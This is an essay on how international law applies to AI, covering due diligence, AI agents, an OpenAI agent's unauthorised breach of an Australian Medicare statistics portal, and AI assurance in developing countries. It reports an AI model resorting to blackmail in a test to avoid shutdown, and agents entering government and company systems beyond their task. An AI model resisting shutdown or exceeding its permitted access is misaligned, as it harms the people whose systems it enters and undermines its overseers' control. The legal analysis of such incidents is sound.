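Van Benthem, Dias and Hollis (2023) looked at the field as a whole in *Information Operations under International Law* and found the existing rules "only partially effective". They gave four reasons, concerning the rules' application, orientation, complexity and enforcement, and called for a new discussion of the merits and shortcomings of a special regime.

Dias was more cautious about new law for AI. In January 2024 she and Rashmin Sagoo, the director of Chatham House's International Law Programme, published *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* in Just Security. They start from the principle that international law is technology-neutral, relying on the nuclear weapons opinion. A few rules concern a specific technology, such as radio, but most are general enough for lawyers to apply to new facts through what Dias and Sagoo call "evolutionary interpretation".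 The ban on intervention, for example, already covers a state that uses AI to interfere in a foreign election. They conclude that AI is not in a legal vacuum and that a treaty is "not a given".

Dias and Sagoo want governments to work out what existing law requires of AI before asking whether it leaves gaps, especially in the protection of vulnerable people. They do not oppose a treaty, but they warn that treaties take years, that the technology may overtake them, and that governments seeking consensus may water down existing standards for AI.

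The cyber norms of 2015 were labelled voluntary, and Israel and the UK later cited that label as a reason to deny a binding duty of due diligence. A weak AI treaty could have the same effect if governments treated it as the only law on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, partly bears out this concern. It lets governments exclude national security activities from its scope, but requires those activities to comply with international law.

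The claim that AI is not in a legal vacuum is sound, but it establishes less for AI than for cyber operations. States carry out many of the disputed cyber operations, whereas most advanced AI is built by companies, which, according to the article, have only a social responsibility to respect human rights. Dias and Sagoo treat the law's generality as an advantage because general rules last. It is also a drawback, since a government that accepts a duty of reasonable care still doesn't know which tests to require before a company releases a model.

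The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that, like the 1992 climate convention, sets out general commitments and a procedure for adding detailed protocols later. They would combine a wide scope with specific obligations on matters where governments already agree. This partly answers the objection that treaties go out of date, because governments can add protocols without renegotiating the convention.

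Others want prohibitions quickly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, went further and published a draft agreement that would limit the computing power used to train a model and provide for verification. Such a limit cannot be derived from the Corfu Channel judgment, however broadly it is interpreted.

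These proposals are compatible with the view that existing law already applies. A treaty can state that it leaves other obligations intact, as UN members said of the cyber norms in 2021, and still add thresholds, inspections and an institution to run them. Villalobos and Maas could use Dias and Sagoo's questions as a guide to what the protocols should cover.

Dias and Sagoo want governments to study existing law before deciding on a treaty, while the red lines campaign thinks there is little time left. Coco and Dias's own account of the law gives the campaign a further argument. Under that account, a state breaches the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles only after harm has occurred, so neither principle makes it responsible merely for allowing a dangerous system to be built. This gap is serious if the worst harm would be irreversible, and a prohibition on building the system would fill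 it.

### "Handle with Care"

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) make the fullest attempt to show what existing law requires of governments. They wrote the chapter in July 2021, before chatbots became widespread, and describe AI mostly as software for a single task, such as recognising faces or selecting targets. They apply the four protective obligations to the design, development and deployment of such systems.

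The Corfu Channel principle depends on what a state knew or should have known. Coco and Dias argue that AI is known to fail in situations it was not trained for, so a state should expect harm when someone uses it in one. In their example, State A lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in State B that the software was not trained to recognise. State A cannot then claim that it did not know about the errors. The argument is convincing for a documented defect like this one. It would go too far if general awareness that AI makes mistakes were enough, because every government would then be treated as knowing about every failure.

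Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm principle requires the utmost care wherever an error could be disastrous, as in a nuclear plant. They also argue that AI's unpredictability does not excuse governments under human rights law, because governments already know about it. In war, states must take precautions to spare civilians. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

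Coco and Dias then recommend measures that could satisfy these duties. They link the measures to particular duties mostly in general terms, but the facial recognition example helps show how they connect.

An **impact assessment** examines a system's training data, accuracy and likely errors before anyone uses it, and continues throughout the system's life. In the example, it would reveal that the software misidentifies people in B. A would then have the knowledge required for the Corfu Channel principle to apply, and could stop the software's use in time. The assessment also helps A meet the no-harm principle, under which the International Court of Justice already requires environmental assessments for some industrial projects. For weapons, Article 36 requires a form of assessment, and Coco and Dias want periodic reviews of systems that continue to learn.

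**Testing and training** turn the findings into precautions. Developers can set a minimum level of accuracy, add a way for operators to take over, or make the system shut down when a safety feature deteriorates. Operators learn where the system fails and how to resist the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These steps are evidence of reasonable effort under all four obligations, and in war they help commanders take the required precautions when choosing weapons.

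**Human involvement and continued oversight** matter most where the law requires a judgement. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian, which is difficult if nobody has time to override the machine. In civilian life, an official who reviews a match before the police make an arrest can protect the suspect's rights. Coco and Dias count oversight as diligence only if it reduces the risk, because people may approve whatever the machine proposes or use it to avoid feeling responsible. They accept that some harmless uses need no human control.

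**Regulation** is how a state reaches private developers. State A's laws could require an assessment before sale, provide for independent audits, and give victims access to a court. Every state must have such laws as part of its minimum apparatus, and they also provide the legal basis that human rights law requires for any restriction of rights. If regulating a company and holding it to account is all a state can do to prevent a violation, Coco and Dias say it must do so.

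One of the chapter's recommendations has aged badly. Coco and Dias advise states to avoid machine learning, and perhaps return to hand-written rules, when nobody can explain a system's decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude the language models that governments now use, because their developers cannot fully explain their outputs. The rest of the chapter depends less on the technology of 2021. *Military AI and Common Article 1*, published by Opinio Juris in July 2026, makes a similar argument for military systems. It derives a duty of care from the obligation to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions and applies that duty from design to use.

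## AI agents, cross-border harm and human rights, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using online services, with little human direction. With the facial recognition software in "Handle with Care", by contrast, a person decides what to do about each match. In a September 2025 policy brief from the Partnership on AI, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, Dias examined what existing law can do about agents. A follow-up article in Just Security, *Governing AI Agents Globally*, sets out the argument on the Partnership's behalf.

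An AI agent can cause harm across borders without anyone having chosen to cause it. A researcher may give an agent a harmless task, and while doing it the agent may enter a computer in a country the researcher never thought about. The damage can be similar to that of a gang encrypting a hospital's records, where someone has chosen to attack even if nobody can prove who. But in the researcher's case no state is involved and nobody meant any harm, so asking who was behind the act doesn't give a lawyer a useful answer.

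Dias starts from existing tools, as she did with cyber operations. She considers binding international law, non-binding norms and accountability mechanisms, all of which predate AI.

### Three tools and two kinds of risk

Dias first considers harm that crosses a border. A Just Security article gives the example of an agent that writes and runs code. A mistake could leave a security flaw in a widely used program, and a criminal could use the same agent to build malware. Under binding law, a state may not use agents to violate another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. The article adds that states "arguably" have a duty of care when they let others develop and deploy agents on their territory, a qualifier warranted by the dispute over due diligence. The duty would cover both malfunction and misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to governments.

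According to the article, international law also protects agents that perform inherently governmental functions, and its examples of these functions include agriculture and financial services. That list is too broad, because private farmers and banks do this work in most countries. If their software counted as performing a government function, a foreign state's hack of almost any large company could violate sovereignty.

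The non-binding norms are mainly those the UN experts wrote in 2015 and the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 declaration that states and companies have endorsed. These norms cover AI agents that act online without needing amendment, because such agents are part of the same digital environment as other software. The norms are more useful against misuse than malfunction, because several concern what a state knowingly does or allows.

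If a state breaks a binding rule, it must stop the breach and repair the harm. The injured state can go to an international court, take countermeasures or turn to the UN Security Council.

The second kind of risk is harm to human rights, which can occur within a single country. An agent has to read private messages, files and calendars to answer someone's mail or book a trip, and it may leak them to another program through a fault or an attack. The article also cites Anthropic's report that, in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and suggests that such manipulation could affect people's right to form opinions freely.

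Human rights treaties require a state not to violate rights through its own AI agents and to protect people from agents that others run. The first duty applies when a health ministry gives an agent access to patients' files. If a bank does the same with customers' files, the state needs privacy laws and someone to enforce them, and the bank has its own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. Exeter Law School scheduled a talk by Dias on agents and human rights for 6 May 2026.

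### The limits of existing law

The article concedes that an agent's actions are "not directly attributable to a state", and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably. It also concedes that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary and that no central body enforces international law.

The concession about attribution is too broad for agents that a government runs. As the cybersecurity scholar Nuno Marques points out, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and other organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a defence ministry deploys an agent, the deployment is an act of the state, and the ministry can't disown the result by saying the software went beyond its task. The gap in attribution does exist for agents that companies and private users run.

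The point about foreseeability is hard to reconcile with "Handle with Care", in which Coco and Dias argued that governments cannot plead AI's unpredictability because they already know about it. The two positions are compatible only if the law specifies what a state must foresee. Many people predicted that agents would enter computers without permission, though nobody could predict which server a particular agent would enter or when. In negligence cases, common-law courts generally ask whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. If international law does the same, AI's unpredictability will rarely excuse a state.

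Enforcement is weakest where it matters most, since many of the leading developers are American. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and it does not let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The article therefore expects accountability to depend largely on states and their domestic legal systems. Those have gaps too, especially for the companies that develop the models, according to Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

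### The recommendations and the United Nations

The article recommends that governments and companies test agents before and after release, detect failures and vulnerabilities, and be open about where they use agents. It also calls for effective remedies for people harmed by agents, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and public education about agents. For high-stakes decisions in areas such as health care, employment and immigration, it recommends human oversight and design limits on what agents can do. These limits matter more for agents than for the software in "Handle with Care". An agent with no outside connection cannot enter a foreign server, even if it behaves badly in a test.

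The article also proposes that the UN appoint a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights, an independent expert who would clarify how existing law applies to agents. There was no clear sign of such an appointment by early December 2026. Two other UN bodies that the article proposes using have made more progress.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has sections on security, on human rights and democracy, and on gaps in the evidence. The panel cannot decide what the law requires, but its findings could have legal weight, because a government will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a failure of a type the panel had already documented.

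The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual forum for governments and others, and the UN General Assembly scheduled its first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a step-by-step programme for it. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* expected the panel to examine AI agents and bring them to the forum's attention. The forum can't bind anyone, and by September some international lawyers wanted faster action. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that warnings from technology executives make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

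### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, says that the agent's task was to research medical spending. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, retrieved public and non-public data. The government has found no evidence that it accessed patients' records. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises.

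OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days after it happened and told the government 30 days later, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). Dias's brief and article predate the breach. The analysis below applies her published arguments to it but is not her own.

The breach is not attributable to the United States. A company's conduct counts as a state's own if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's test of its own agent meets any of these conditions. Cory Alpert notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that the US government ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have done so either. General influence over the company would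 not be enough, because the International Court of Justice required control over the particular operations when Nicaragua sued the United States over rebels whom the US had armed and financed.

Only states owe each other respect for sovereignty, so the United States did not infringe Australia's. It still matters whether the same intrusion by the US government would have infringed it, because the Corfu Channel principle covers only acts contrary to another state's rights. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 gives two bases for a violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that its review had found no deleted data and no lasting access. Nothing indicates that the agent interrupted the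 service. Norway would look at the nature, scale and consequences of the intrusion, and the Czech Republic's list focuses on significant disruption. A single intrusion with such limited effects probably would not violate sovereignty on either view. France, however, treats any cyberattack by a state on its systems as a breach of sovereignty.

In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Dias's co-author Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a case in which a state uses an AI model to defend its networks and the model, without its operators' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem assumes that the sovereignty rule exists and asks whether it requires intent. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent, so intent matters only if the particular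 rule requires it. The Norwegian and Czech positions describe sovereignty mainly in terms of effects, which suggests that a state can violate it by accident.

Marques reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that responsibility should depend on effects, causation and foreseeability, because AI can make it impossible to establish what anyone intended. If a state deploys a system without adequate testing or supervision, he would treat the harm from its predictable behaviour as foreseeable. He relies mainly on the International Court of Justice's "scale and effects" test, which concerns armed attacks and so supports a similar approach to sovereignty only by analogy.

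A rule that ignores intent altogether is open to objections. Non-intervention probably requires some purpose, because it is hard to coerce a government by accident. Alpert warns that leaders may mistake an accident for an attack. A rule without intent would also allow countermeasures against a government that did not know what its software was doing. Such a government could plead force majeure, a defence that applies when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. But the defence fails if the state assumed the risk, as it arguably does when it releases an agent known to exceed its instructions.

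The case that the United States failed in due diligence over the June breach is weak, because OpenAI itself did not discover the breach until August and there is no evidence that the American government knew of it sooner. The no-harm principle does not require a violation of Australia's rights, but it does require significant harm. The clearest harm was the work the breach created for Australian officials, and when Stone asked what it had cost, nobody could tell him.

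The delay in notifying Australia supports a better argument, that a law requiring developers to report intrusions promptly would be a reasonable measure of diligence. Such a law would also give the home government the knowledge its other duties depend on. Under the 2015 UN norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and Stone wants disclosure to be a legal duty.

Whether earlier incidents made the breach foreseeable depends on when they happened and when they became public. The best-known incident, in which OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face, happened in July, so it could not have made the June breach foreseeable. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring, but van Benthem's chronology shows that the public learned of this only in September. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees who complained,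 months before the Hugging Face incident, that it was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily. This is evidence of what OpenAI, rather than the US government, could foresee.

In June the American government had general warnings and laboratory results like Anthropic's. This is probably not the knowledge of a specific, documented defect that would trigger the Corfu Channel principle, but it makes a better case under the no-harm principle. The position changed in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several intrusions and there were reports of attempts on American government sites. If the United States takes no reasonable measures now, it will find it hard to argue that the next such intrusion was unforeseeable.

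If the agent had copied patients' records, the patients' strongest claim would be against their own government, as in the hospital attack. A claim against the United States would depend on whether its obligations extend to people abroad, which it has long denied.

Australia has directed its response at OpenAI, as Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*. The government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Just Security article predicted this approach, but it suits a country with some leverage over the company. OpenAI has staff and lobbyists in Australia, and many poorer countries lack comparable leverage over the companies whose agents may reach them.

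### Checking AI systems in developing economies

Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but it still took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. Many governments have much less capacity to find faults in AI systems or respond to them. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), written for the Partnership on AI, addresses this problem. AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Developers can do this themselves, but much of the paper concerns independent checks by auditors, universities and civil society groups.

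Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia. One difficulty is that most tests come from rich countries. For example, a standard test for bias in language models covers race, religion and gender but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to rewrite the questions, have people check them for relevance, translate them into seven languages and design new measures before they could run any experiments.

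The other difficulty is money. A broad Stanford evaluation of 30 language models cost about $38,000 in access fees for closed models and used an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. About 75 percent of the world's AI processor clusters are in the United States. Brazil initially allocated about $7 million to AI trust and safety and India about $2 million, while the American AI safety institute received $82 million in 2025.

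Dias recommends that each country first assess its national AI risks, based on internationally recognised human rights, to decide what to check. It should then choose methods that suit its circumstances, invest in skills and infrastructure, and set criteria through laws, norms or technical standards. She also wants developing countries to share knowledge and pool resources with each other and with richer countries. Foreign developers should give local assessors access to their models, data and documentation. Governments may hesitate to require this, because the EU's AI rules drew threats of tariffs and most developing economies could not withstand such pressure.

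Dias argues that assurance can be a form of human rights due diligence, through which states fulfil their duty to protect people. That duty varies with a state's resources, so a state that cannot afford the tests has less to do. But some of the steps Dias proposes, such as reviewing existing research and holding workshops with affected communities, are cheap. Poverty is therefore a poor excuse for a government not knowing which AI systems its hospitals and police use.

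A standard that adjusts to capacity is fair to poor states but can leave their people unprotected, because a government may do everything the law requires and still miss a dangerous fault. The states where the developers are based are best able to find that fault, but governments dispute how much those states owe to people abroad.
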